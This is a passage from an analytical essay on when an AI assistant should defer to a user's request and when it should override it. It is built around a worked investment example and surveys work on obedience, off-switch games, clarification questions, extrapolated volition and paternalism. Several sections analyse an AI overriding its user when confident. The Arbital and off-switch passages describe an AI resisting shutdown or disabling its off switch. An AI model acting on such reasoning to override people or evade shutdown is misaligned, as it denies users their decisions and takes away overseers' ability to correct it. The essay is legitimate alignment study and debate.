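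Such a sum can cancel out impatience. Suppose that on each of three days, Ana counts that day's pleasures twice as heavily as those of the other two. If the planner gives her preferences on each day equal weight, every day's pleasures get a total weight of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, just as they would count equally for a patient Ana planning ahead. Naik and Reck prove that this holds whether or not the planner regards impatience as a mistake. The result depends on Ana being equally impatient every day and on her still caring about days that have passed.

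The sum makes sense only if values in different frames are on the same scale. If the assistant measured the morning's values in cents and the evening's in euros, the morning's would dominate the sum just because their numbers were larger. Naik and Reck suggest measuring an option by the amount of money that would be just as good, starting from a baseline situation. This works if the frames agree about how good the baseline is and how much extra money is worth. They accept that such agreement is plausible in some models and not in others. It is doubtful for Ana, because what changes overnight may be how she weighs money against her friend.

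### How caution changes the ranking

Suppose the assistant has solved this problem and scored two policies on a common scale. Policy A, transferring the 6,000 euros Ana asked for, is worth 100 points if her evening self is right and 16 if her morning self is right. Policy B, transferring 2,000 euros, is worth 52 either way. The assistant considers both frames equally likely to reveal her true preference.

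| Rule | A: transfer €6,000 | B: transfer €2,000 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58 | 52 | A |
| Average of square roots | 7.00 | 7.21 | B |
| Worst case | 16 | 52 | B |

The average ignores how far apart the frames are. Taking the square root of each score before averaging makes a gain count for less when the score is already high, so A's 100 points in the evening no longer make up for its 16 in the morning. Under this rule, A is as good as a policy worth 49 points for certain, which is 9 points below A's plain average of 58 because the frames disagree.

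Naik and Reck call this attitude "paternalistic risk aversion", because the planner is cautious on the person's behalf. Ana herself may enjoy taking risks. They show that the score depends approximately on the mean and the variance of the option's value across frames:

score ≈ ω(mean) + ½ × ω″(mean) × variance

The function ω converts points into the units that the planner averages, here by taking the square root. Its second derivative, ω″, measures how the curve bends and is negative for a square root, so a larger variance lowers the score. Policy A has a mean of 58 and a variance of 42², or 1,764. The square root of 58 is about 7.62 and the penalty is about 0.50, so the formula gives 7.12. That is slightly above the exact score of 7.00 but still below B's 7.21.

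Whether the penalty is justified depends on what the points measure. Naik and Reck prove that a planner who follows the expected-utility axioms always has some measure of welfare for which the plain average is correct. If the points are that measure, taking square roots penalizes A for no reason. If they are amounts of money, a penalty may be right, because an extra euro usually matters less to someone who has more. The penalty then reflects how Ana values money, and the assistant's uncertainty alone does not justify increasing it.

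The worst-case rule instead applies when a planner has no grounds for choosing one exact set of weights, a situation economists call ambiguity. Naik and Reck's planner then works out an option's average value under each set of weights that seems plausible, and judges the option by the lowest result.

If the assistant thinks the evening's weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, A's lowest average is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 16 = 49.6, so the assistant chooses B, whose lowest average is 52. If the range is only 0.45 to 0.55, A's lowest average is 53.8, and the assistant chooses A. The policies tie at a weight of about 0.43. When every weight from 0 to 1 is plausible, each policy's lowest average is its score in the frame where it does worst, as in the bottom row of the table.

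That extreme version is hard to accept as a general rule. If A were worth 100 in the evening and 51 in the morning, the assistant would still choose B, giving up a possible 48 points to avoid losing 1. The result also depends heavily on which frames are included. Adding one in which Ana has just quarrelled with her friend could make almost any investment look terrible. A narrower range of weights reduces both problems, but the assistant then needs a reason for excluding the other weights.

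### Defaults and taxes

Naik and Reck apply the worst-case rule to pension defaults. If the planner knows which rate an employee would choose for herself, making it the default is best on every view, because she gets the rate she wants without effort. If the planner can only guess that rate, the best policy is either to make the expected rate the default or to set a default so extreme that nearly everyone opts out.

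Extreme defaults are attractive when the costs of leaving are mostly imaginary. In Naik and Reck's model, a planner who believes the costs are mostly imaginary should keep the extreme default if they doubt this only slightly, and switch to the expected rate once their doubt passes a threshold. A planner whose best guess favours the expected rate never needs to switch. On Goldin and Reck's figures, a planner who considers every value of π plausible would choose the 6% default, because its worst case is a loss of about $200 instead of $1,760. A planner who is sure that π is below 0.08 would still require people to choose.

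Caution can raise or lower the best tax. Suppose a customer values each sugary drink at 1 euro more in the shop than she does at home. If the planner gives the two frames equal weight, the best tax is 50 cents a drink, with the revenue returned to her. Suppose instead that the planner considers any weight from 30% to 70% plausible for her view at home. A cautious planner prepares for the worst case, which gives that view 70% because she values the drinks less at home, so the tax rises to 70 cents.

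If she instead values each portion of vegetables at 1 euro less in the shop than at home, equal weights would justify a subsidy of 50 cents. Her purchases now look worse by her valuation in the shop, so the worst case puts only 30% of the weight on her view at home, and the subsidy falls to 30 cents. The same rule strengthens the correction for drinks and weakens it for vegetables. Both results assume that buying none is equally good in both frames.

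### Caution can count against the request

These rules penalize options on which the frames disagree. In Ana's case, the option they disagree on is the 6,000 euros she asked for, so a cautious assistant would be more likely to override her than one that took the average.

Suppose the roles were reversed, with the same numbers. Ana asks for a transfer of 2,000, worth 52 points in both frames, and the assistant considers investing 6,000 instead, worth 100 points in one frame and 16 in the other. The square-root and worst-case rules both favour doing as she asked, while the average favours overriding her. None of these rules takes into account which option she requested.

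Premise 3 is about how much weight a source gets. The square-root calculation keeps the weights of the evening and the morning equal and changes only how the options are assessed. Inverse-variance weighting, by contrast, gives a noisier reading less weight. The worst-case rule also changes the weights, but it shifts them towards whichever frame makes the option look worst, even if that frame is less reliable.

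A designer who wanted caution to protect people's requests would therefore have to add something to these rules, such as measuring each option's gain or loss against doing as the person asked. Her request then has a value of zero in every frame. Transferring 2,000 instead of 6,000 loses 48 points if the evening frame is right and gains 36 if the morning frame is, so a worst-case planner would do as she asked. But the uncertainty itself doesn't make her request the right baseline. Someone who measured against keeping the money in the bank could reach a different answer from the same preferences.

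### Preferences that no choice has revealed

Naik and Reck's third assumption is that the true preference appears in at least one of the frames on the planner's list, but an idealized preference may appear in none of them, so these rules can miss it. For example, Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, might ask for milk whether he is calm or upset, today or tomorrow, because he does not know what is wrong with him in any of these frames. His choices never conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks milk above clear fluids, as does any weighted sum or worst case over the same frames.

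Bernheim and Rangel could exclude Lonnie's choices because he does not know he is dehydrated, but then no choices between the two drinks would remain. Their framework also treats information as part of what a person is choosing between, not part of the frame. If Lonnie knew he was dehydrated, he would therefore face different options, and his choice would not contradict the earlier ones.

The same thing happens when someone overlooks an option. Naik and Reck exclude such cases because a person who never notices *y* when *x* is available might always choose *x*, even if *y* is better. If Ana only hears about her friend's restaurant, her record may contain no choice in which she seriously considered another use for the money.

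Other people's choices can sometimes help estimate what a person would prefer. Naik and Reck discuss a study of sugary drinks in which economists treated some consumers as experts because they knew the health risks and reported no trouble with self-control. The economists used what these people drank to estimate what similar consumers would drink if they made no mistakes. But people who care a lot about their health may be more likely to learn about it, so the experts may drink less because their tastes differ. An assistant that consulted accountants about Ana's investment could make the same error, since people who value security may be more likely to become accountants.

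The assistant could also list everything Ana might want after learning the closure rates and taking a calm week, treat each possibility as a frame, and apply the formulas. But the weights and values would then come from its own predictions. An option that did better under every preference on the list could still be worse for her if the list left out what she would really want. In Naik and Reck's framework, agreement between frames is evidence because Ana's true preference is guaranteed to be among them, whereas the assistant's predictions may agree only because they share a mistake.

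## Asking, waiting and requiring more certainty to act

An assistant that is unsure what Ana would want on reflection can adjust how much weight it gives its estimate, but it can also ask her, wait while she thinks, or require stronger evidence before acting against her request. It could also just do whatever she says.

### Following orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what a robot loses by always following orders. In the paper's model, a person orders a robot to take an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want what is best for the person, but only she knows what that is. An action's value depends on its features, such as speed or cost, and on how much she cares about each one. She makes random mistakes, as in the noisy-choice model, so her orders are evidence of what she values but are not always the best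 she could give.

An obedient robot carries out every order. Another robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much its user cares about each feature, and takes the action that estimate favours. Suppose Ana has told her assistant nine times to book the morning train, then asks for a night train that is slower and costs more. An obedient assistant books the night train, but one that infers her preferences may decide that she misread the timetable.

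Milli and colleagues proved that the second robot does at least as well on average as the obedient robot at every step, if it has a correct model of the person and acts on the average of what she might value. The two robots always act alike only if she never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the second robot eventually gains over the obedient one, although it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

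The robot's model could be wrong, for instance about how often she makes mistakes. This does no harm to a robot that picks the preferences that make her orders most likely. A wrong β multiplies all the values it infers by the same number, as with Ana's loans, so the best action stays the same. But a wrong β can mislead a robot that averages over everything she might value, even though that robot performs better when the model is correct. It starts with a prior expectation about her, and β affects how quickly her orders outweigh it. If the robot overestimates how careless she is, it will rely on that expectation for too long.

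Missing features are a more serious problem. Suppose an assistant judges investments only by return and risk. Ana asks it to put 6,000 euros into her friend's restaurant, although a savings bond offers a better return at less risk. The bond is better however she weighs return against risk, and the assistant's model has no way to represent loyalty, so it has to treat her request as a mistake.

In simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than the obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features instead of too few.

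They also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one would be the best choice under any preferences its model allows. If too many orders fail the test, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Similarly, an assistant that repeatedly couldn't explain Ana's orders would have reason to doubt itself before doubting her.

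Most earlier models of this kind had around ten possible goals or fewer, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10^400. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) found that a person may be unable to correct a robot that has misunderstood her, even with only two possible goals.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build either shape A or shape B. At one point, A requires a block at the side, while for B a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person wants A, but the robot gives A only a 30% chance. She places a block at the side. Someone building A would always do this, and someone building B would do it half the time, so the robot's probability for A rises to:

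0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it completes B. Placing a block on top would only have strengthened its mistaken belief. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, no move she can make will stop it from completing B.

This robot interprets her moves as if she were working alone. Lazarski and Fisac show that the problem disappears if the robot assumes she is choosing her moves to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that could only mean B, so a block at the side must mean A. Similarly, if the assistant questions Ana's request and she repeats it, she is responding to its doubts, so her second message is stronger evidence than an order repeated without thinking.

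### The value of asking

The robots in Milli and colleagues' model learn from orders but never ask questions. Suppose Ana's assistant is considering overriding her request. The override would gain her 10 points if the assistant is right about what she would want on reflection, and lose her 20 points if it is wrong. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that it is right. Following her request is worth 0 points. Asking her takes a minute of her time, which loses her 1 point.

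- Override: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Follow the request: 0
- Ask, then do as she answers: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

If the assistant could only override her plan or follow it, it should follow the plan. But if her answer is reliable, asking her is better than either, because the assistant then changes the plan only when the change would help her.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this. Its robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person stop it. If she stops it exactly when the plan would harm her, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan would help or harm her. The proof uses the same reasoning as the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

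The benefit shrinks as the robot grows more confident. The table shows this for Ana's assistant, with the same gains and losses as before.

| Chance that the override helps | Override | Follow the request | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Follow |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 5 | Ask |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 8 | Ask |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 8.9 | Override |

Asking is best when the chance is between 10% and 95%. Above 95%, an assistant that maximizes expected value will override Ana without asking her.

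Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues against relying on uncertainty to keep AI systems under control. Once a system has learned all it can by observing people, it has no reason to keep deferring to them. A capable system could foresee this and resist being shut down before then, so that it can finish learning and act on the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from whether she stops it. A robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

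If the system has learned what people really value, little harm may come if it stops seeking their answers. Arbital grants that most of the problem would disappear if the system were guaranteed to learn this. The danger is that the system becomes confident but is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is sure it should serve human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is.

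An assistant that considers only return and risk could make the same kind of error. It might become 99% sure that Ana would not want to invest in the restaurant, because none of its hypotheses involve her friend. If it is right in only 80% of the cases where it reports 99%, overriding her gains her 4 points on average, while asking would gain her 7. A designer therefore has reason to make an assistant ask even when it reports near certainty, at least until someone has checked its reported confidence against what users later say.

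Designers can also make an AI too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that were more uncertain than the evidence warranted. These robots had a stronger incentive to let people stop them, but beyond a certain point the extra uncertainty made them less useful, especially when they had more actions to choose from.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that estimates how useful a question would be before asking it. A language model lists several things the user might mean, simulates how the user would answer the question in each case, and works out how much better the assistant could then act. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

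They tested it on household tasks such as making breakfast for a simulated user with hidden preferences, like avoiding dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions asked about five times as many but satisfied only 44%. The new assistant also did about six points better than one that always asked.

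In a second test, users asked ambiguous questions. Two methods that focused on reducing uncertainty did about as well as the new assistant but, with one of the language models, asked them 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Much of what an assistant doesn't know about a person doesn't affect what it should do. Ana's assistant may not know whether she prefers Italian or French food, but it doesn't need to ask when her answer wouldn't change how much she invests.

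Asking is also worth less when the user can easily correct a mistake. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct an answer afterwards, their assistant asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, even counting the corrections. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) notes that grammar checkers now often correct errors without asking permission. Acting without permission seems reasonable for a comma, which the writer can restore in a second, but much less so for a transfer of 6,000 euros. General-purpose reasoning models were poor at judging when to ask. They asked for fewer clarifications when set to reason harder, and seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to a question they might have misunderstood.

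### When the answer comes from Ana as she is

The simulated users in the household tasks answered from a fixed list of preferences, so they knew what they wanted. But if the assistant asks Ana what she would want with more information and a calm week, she has to predict the answer with the same beliefs and in the same mood that led to her request.

Random errors in her answer reduce the value of asking gradually. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. The assistant then misses some helpful changes, which costs 6*e* on average, and makes some harmful ones, which costs 8*e*:

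value of asking = 5 − 14*e*

If she is wrong 20% of the time, asking is still worth 2.2 points. If she is wrong more than about 36% of the time, the assistant would do better to follow her request without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an extreme case, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. When the robot's beliefs about the value of its plan follow a bell curve, the gain from letting a person decide is:

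gain = variance × responsiveness − |average value| × chance that she overrules the robot

The variance measures how unsure the robot is about the plan's value. Responsiveness measures how much more likely she is to allow a plan as it gets better for her. The toddler's decision hardly depends on whether the car is driving well, and the car has little uncertainty about where it should go, so the first term is tiny and the gain is negative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to beliefs of any shape and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

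Systematic errors are worse than random ones. If Ana greatly overestimates how many restaurants survive, she may reject a lower sum whether or not she would want it on reflection. The assistant would then lose 1 point by asking and learn nothing.

The obvious remedy is to inform people before asking them. Once Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, knows what milk would do to him, his answer is useful. If the assistant tells Ana the closure rates and then asks for a figure, it has carried out part of the idealization instead of having to predict it. But it has to pass on enough of what it knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that when an AI has information that a person lacks, it may do best to avoid being switched off, even if she is perfectly rational. In their model, more communication never makes the expected result worse, but when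 communication is limited, adding more sometimes makes the AI defer less.

Informing Ana also lets the assistant influence her answer, because it chooses which facts to mention and how to describe them. If it expects her to settle on 2,000, it may present the facts in a way that leads her there, and her agreement would then be weak evidence that the estimate was right. To guard against this, the assistant could ask how she would like to decide before it shows her any figures. She might want to see the restaurant's accounts or talk to her sister first.

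Waiting can give Ana the calm week, which is the other part of the idealization. Suppose her answer today would be wrong 20% of the time and her answer next week only 5% of the time, but the delay subtracts 2 points because her friend needs the money. Asking today is worth 2.2 points, as before. Waiting and then asking is worth 5 − 14 × 0.05 − 2 = 2.3 points, which is slightly better. If the delay subtracted 3 points, asking today would be better.

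The assistant might not have to delay everything. A reader commenting on *CEV*, an online essay about Yudkowsky's proposal, suggests that an AI should act only on what people's current wishes and their idealized wishes share. Ana's request and the assistant's estimate both include investing at least 2,000 euros. The assistant could propose transferring that much now and reconsidering the other 4,000 in a week. This is a sensible compromise if the estimate is roughly right, but if Ana would invest nothing on reflection, even the first 2,000 is too much.

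### Spread, muddle and distance

Asking, informing and waiting work only if the person can reach the better answer in time. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules also cover cases where she can't. He wrote them for an AI serving humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition", the idealized wishes that people share, but he introduced the idea with the example of one person, Fred, and the two boxes.

When Fred asks for box A but the diamond is in box B, his helper can advise him to ask for B, open both boxes, hand over B, secretly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make the mistake and learn from it. Opening the boxes has an advantage that Yudkowsky doesn't mention, which is that Fred will also see if the helper is wrong about where the diamond is. Handing over B or moving the diamond works only if the helper is right. Similarly, an assistant that shows Ana the closure rates lets her see the evidence for herself,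 while one that quietly transfers 2,000 euros relies on its own guess.

Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance because he would accept the correction as soon as he looked. In Yudkowsky's example of a medium distance, Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he did, he would be horrified by his plan, but if asked today, he would probably repeat his stated reason. At a long distance, Fred would now find what he would want on reflection incomprehensible, as present Joe finds galaxy Joe's mirrored machines.

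Distance is therefore a rough measure of how well asking would work. It differs from spread, or unpredictability, because a distant wish can be easy to predict. An assistant might be nearly certain what Ana would want after ten years of studying finance. But she couldn't confirm it now, so the assistant couldn't find a mistake in its reasoning by asking her. That is a reason for caution even when the assistant reports a small margin of error.

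Asking also has limited use when a person's wishes are muddled, or self-contradictory. If Ana would resent having invested and would also resent having stayed out, asking her more often won't help.

Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and gave no formula for combining them, but he illustrated why they should weaken the case for "do this" much faster than the case for "don't". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. In general, he required more agreement among people's idealized wishes to steer towards a specific future than to avoid one.

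A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, calls the proposal far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at such an AI, but keeps this preference for restraint. If people's idealized wishes agree that nobody should be turned into paperclips but do not agree on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and leave the toppings alone. Arbital also suggests that one person might inspect the result before the AI acts on it, and could approve or reject it but not change it.

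### Acting and refraining

The best argument for this asymmetry is that actions are often harder to undo than delays. Suppose an assistant can transfer Ana's 6,000 euros today or wait a week while she thinks it over. The transfer makes her 10 points better off if she would still want it after that week and 10 points worse off if she wouldn't, and the two are equally likely. Transferring the money today is then worth 0 on average. Waiting loses her 1 point, but the assistant can then follow her decision, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average.

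If the friend had promised to return the money on request, the asymmetry would disappear. Suppose undoing the transfer would lose only 1 point. Transferring today and undoing it if necessary has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, which is better than waiting. The cheesecakes are similar, since people who keep them can still throw them away later.

Another argument is that it can be easier to know that an option is bad than which option is best. The assistant might be 90% sure that on reflection Ana would invest less than 4,000 euros, but have only a 30% chance of guessing the amount to within 500 euros. It would then have good evidence against transferring 6,000 euros but poor evidence for transferring 2,000.

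Neither argument requires a special rule for actions. An assistant that compares expected values already needs more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. If it can't ask, it should override only when:

chance of being right > possible loss / (possible gain + possible loss)

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, the threshold for acting is two thirds. If the loss were 90, it would be 90%. The calculation also includes the value of keeping options open, as long as the assistant considers what Ana may decide later. A designer who adds a further penalty for acting therefore counts the same danger twice. The exception is an overconfident assistant, whose estimates of both chances and harms are suspect. A simple rule that demands extra certainty may then prevent more mistakes than it causes.

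The asymmetry also supports the argument for discounting only in some cases, because it favours leaving things as they are, whether or not the person has asked for that. Ana has asked the assistant to act, and it estimates that on reflection she would not want it to, at least with 4,000 of the 6,000 euros. Yudkowsky's rule discounts an estimated wish against acting relatively little, so it favours holding that money back. If Ana had instead told the assistant to leave her savings alone, and it estimated that on reflection she would invest 2,000, the same rule would favour doing as she asked.

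This leads to the objection that the rule favours the status quo. Yudkowsky came to share this worry while writing the essay, deciding that his rules about agreement could make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first design. He then treated the rules as optional, to be included in the AI's starting design only if they didn't get in the way of improving it.

He also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they could have stopped whatever horrified them, they would have stopped moral progress along with the mistakes. Unlike the "don't" in his rule, which comes from people as they would become, that veto would belong to people as they are. But both make it easier to stop a change than to make one, and stopping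 a change does harm when the existing situation is unjust.

It isn't always clear what counts as refraining, either. Suppose Ana's bank sends her friend 200 euros a month under a standing order, and the assistant thinks that on reflection she would want to stop. Cancelling the order is an action and letting it run is not, but letting it run spends money she can't get back, while she can reinstate a cancelled order in a minute. A rule that required more certainty for acting than for refraining would favour the wrong option here. It would be better to compare how hard each mistake would be to undo.

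Inaction can be irreversible too. Suppose the landlord will let the premises to someone else unless Ana's friend pays a deposit by Friday, which he can't do without her money. If the assistant holds the money for a week, Ana loses the option to invest. If there is a 60% chance that she would want the investment on reflection, with 10 points to gain or lose as before, transferring the money is worth 2 points and holding it back is worth 0. If the assistant can't reach her, it should make the transfer. If it can reach her before Friday, and her answer is reliable, asking is worth 5.

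## Whether a person's own choice counts apart from its accuracy

Suppose Ana's assistant can predict without error what she would choose on reflection. It has told her the closure rates, and that after a calm week she would settle on 2,000 euros. Ana believes it, but she doesn't want to wait, and she again tells it to transfer 6,000 today.

The assistant is certain what Ana would want on reflection, though not whether the restaurant will succeed. Uncertainty about her wishes therefore can't be a reason to transfer 6,000. If the assistant still has a reason to do so, it must be that the decision is hers.

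Respect for Ana's decision is a reason to transfer the 6,000 euros she chose, and the assistant has to judge whether anything outweighs it. Averaging two noisy readings of the same quantity makes sense, but Ana did not choose 4,000 euros, so transferring that amount would not partly respect her decision.

The prediction also covers only the sum Ana would choose, not whether she would want the assistant to impose that sum on her. After the calm week, she might think 2,000 was right and still be furious if the assistant had ignored her. Even a strict supporter of premise 1 should then favour transferring the 6,000, because what Ana would want on reflection includes how her assistant treats her instructions. If she would instead be glad that the assistant had ignored her, the transfer is harder to defend, because only a reason that doesn't come from her reflective wishes could favour it.

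### The value of deciding for oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A perfect predictor would make that false. But he also argued that choosing exercises observation, judgement and self-control, which grow stronger only with use. This second argument would hold even with perfect prediction, because an assistant that always replaced Ana's chosen sum with the right one would invest her savings well but give her no practice in investing them. The argument is stronger against years of overrides than against a single one.

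Mill went further and held that a sensible person's own way of arranging his life is best simply "because it is his own mode". His view would favour the 6,000 even if Ana would be glad of the override. But the assistant would then be putting self-direction ahead of what she would care about on reflection, which also imposes a value on her.

People also learn from their mistakes. Suppose investing 6,000 instead of 2,000 would leave Ana 30 points worse off, but losing the money would teach her to refuse friends and make each of her next ten financial decisions 4 points better. She would end up 10 points better off overall, or 10 points worse off if she had only five such decisions ahead of her.

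A perfect predictor could work out what Ana would learn from her own choice, and a well-informed Ana-Plus would take it into account when advising the actual Ana. The value of learning is therefore a reason to define the target more broadly, but it doesn't show that a choice counts apart from its consequences. Ana may also learn little, because good investments sometimes fail and one bankrupt restaurant would be weak evidence that she had decided badly.

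Robert Sugden, one of the economists who doubted that Joe has a true preference between cake and fruit, proposed a standard that doesn't refer to preferences. He argued in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) and in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that people are better served when they have more opportunity to get whatever they might want, even if their wants are inconsistent. One set of options offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and more.

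If the assistant does as it is told, Ana can invest any sum up to 10,000 euros. If it always substitutes her reflective choice, she can invest only 2,000. By Sugden's criterion she has lost something, even though she would have chosen 2,000 on reflection. To him, a responsible person treats her past, present and future choices as her own, even when they conflict. On this view, the difference between what Ana wants tonight and what she would want next week is not an error that someone else should correct.

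The criterion doesn't settle many practical choices. For example, an assistant might be able to negotiate either a larger share of the profits or a right to withdraw the money early, and neither contract contains all the options of the other. The criterion also works poorly for people who want fewer options. Sugden doubts that this wish is as common as behavioural economists suppose, but when Allcott and colleagues offered people a way to limit their phone use, most set limits and kept them.

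Sugden's approach can accommodate people who would be glad of an override if they choose the limits themselves. Ana could tell her assistant in January to hold any transfer above 3,000 euros for a week, whatever she says at the time. Being able to set this limit would give her an extra option in January, though setting it would leave her fewer options later. When the assistant held a transfer, it would be following her instruction, not its own prediction.

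### What planners don't know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman reach a similar conclusion about paternalism, but their reason depends on uncertainty. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) and the book *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), they argue that a planner who wants to correct people's choices needs a lot of information that planners seldom have. The planner must know what people truly prefer, how strong each bias is, how the biases interact, what people already do to control them, and how all this varies from person to person.

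An assistant that corrects only some of a person's biases can end up further from what she would want without them than her own request was. Suppose Ana would invest 5,000 euros if she had no biases. Her optimism about friends adds 3,000 and her exaggerated fear of losing money subtracts 2,000, so she asks for 6,000. An assistant that noticed only the optimism would remove its effect and transfer 3,000. That is 2,000 euros away from the right sum, while Ana's request was only 1,000 away.

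Protecting people from their own choices can also weaken their efforts to control themselves. If Ana knows she finds it hard to refuse friends, she may keep most of her savings in an account that requires a month's notice. Once an assistant starts protecting her, she may stop using that account. She would then be worse off than before whenever the assistant was wrong or unavailable.

These are good reasons for caution, but a perfect predictor would know both biases and foresee that Ana would close the account. An assistant with years of one person's records also avoids some of the difficulties a government faces when it sets one rule for millions. Rizzo and Whitman's argument therefore supports premise 2, but it weakens as predictions improve. If the assistant knows exactly what Ana would want, the argument gives it no reason to transfer the 6,000.

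### When deferring seems wrong

The best-known objection to relying on actual preferences is that people adapt them to bad circumstances. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished this change, which happens unnoticed and relieves frustration, from deliberately learning to want what one can have. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in rural India who expressed no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

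Li (2026) raises the same worry in AI research in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, citing the economist Amartya Sen for the point that preferences adapted to constrained circumstances may not reflect people's ideal ones. An assistant that learned from such preferences could help keep people in those circumstances. For example, if Ana had grown up in a family whose women handed their wages to a brother, and she asked the assistant to send him hers every month, it would carry out the arrangement more reliably than the family had.

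Adaptation is also a problem for idealized preferences. Ana may know what the arrangement costs her, think about it calmly for a week and still want to pay. A perfect prediction of what she would choose on reflection would then include the same adaptation as her request. To object to the payments, the assistant would have to idealize her preferences differently, for example by asking what she would want if she had lived on her own income, or use a standard that doesn't come from her preferences. Nussbaum's standard is a list of central capabilities that she thinks everyone should have, including health and control over one's surroundings. She wants governments to secure these capabilities and leave people free not to use them.

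In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against treating people in Ana's position as if they could not think for themselves. Ana may be making a sensible bargain if her brother is the only person who would take her in when she lost her job. Holding back the payments would take away her security without replacing it. Khader recommends discussing suspect preferences with the people who hold them and improving the conditions that produced them. For an assistant, that might mean offering to open an account in Ana's own name. This is a good answer, though a weaker one if Ana can't speak freely because her brother reads her messages.

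Addiction raises a different difficulty, because the person may already reject the preference. Suppose Ana is addicted to gambling, and at two in the morning she asks the assistant to move 500 euros to a betting account. If she told it last week to refuse such requests, refusing follows her own instruction. Both instructions are actual preferences, but the earlier one deserves priority because she gave it to override requests like the later one.

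Without an earlier instruction, the assistant has to judge whether Ana is capable of deciding. Kanwal and Tran (2026) note in *Constructive Alignment* that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or because of an illness. Mill made exceptions for children, for the delirious and for people too agitated to reflect. These exceptions are easy to abuse, because an assistant could attribute any request it considers unwise to agitation. It should therefore look for signs other than the content of the request, such as increasingly large bets to win back losses. A forecast that Ana will change her mind is not such a sign, since people who are capable of deciding often change their minds.

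Deception is the easiest of these cases to answer. If the friend has shown Ana forged accounts, she has decided to invest in a business that does not exist as he described it. Mill argues that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. This doesn't infringe the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky and the man can reflect, Mill thinks others may only warn him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the idea in *Harm to Self* (1986), where he defends interfering with a dangerous choice to find out whether it is voluntary, but not overruling a voluntary one. So the assistant can hold the transfer until Ana has seen the real accounts and still claim to respect her decision.

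All three objections are about whether a request expresses a decision the person was in a position to make. In the test case, nobody has deceived Ana, she is not ill, and she has heard the prediction that she will change her mind. The objections are therefore not reasons against transferring the 6,000 to her friend.

They also don't show how much her decision should weigh. Respect seems enough when the predicted regret is about money she can earn again. It is less clearly enough if the assistant knows that she will need the 6,000 for an operation in the spring. Mill would not let a person sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that his argument protects. One could extend this to other choices that would leave someone with few options, but it would not cover the loss of 4,000 euros.

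### Systems that change what they measure

The assistant affects Ana's preferences as well as observing them. It selects the news she reads about restaurants, and its tone when she mentions her friend may make her warmer or cooler towards him. Micah Carroll and colleagues show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that standard ways of training AI systems can reward this influence even when nobody intends it.

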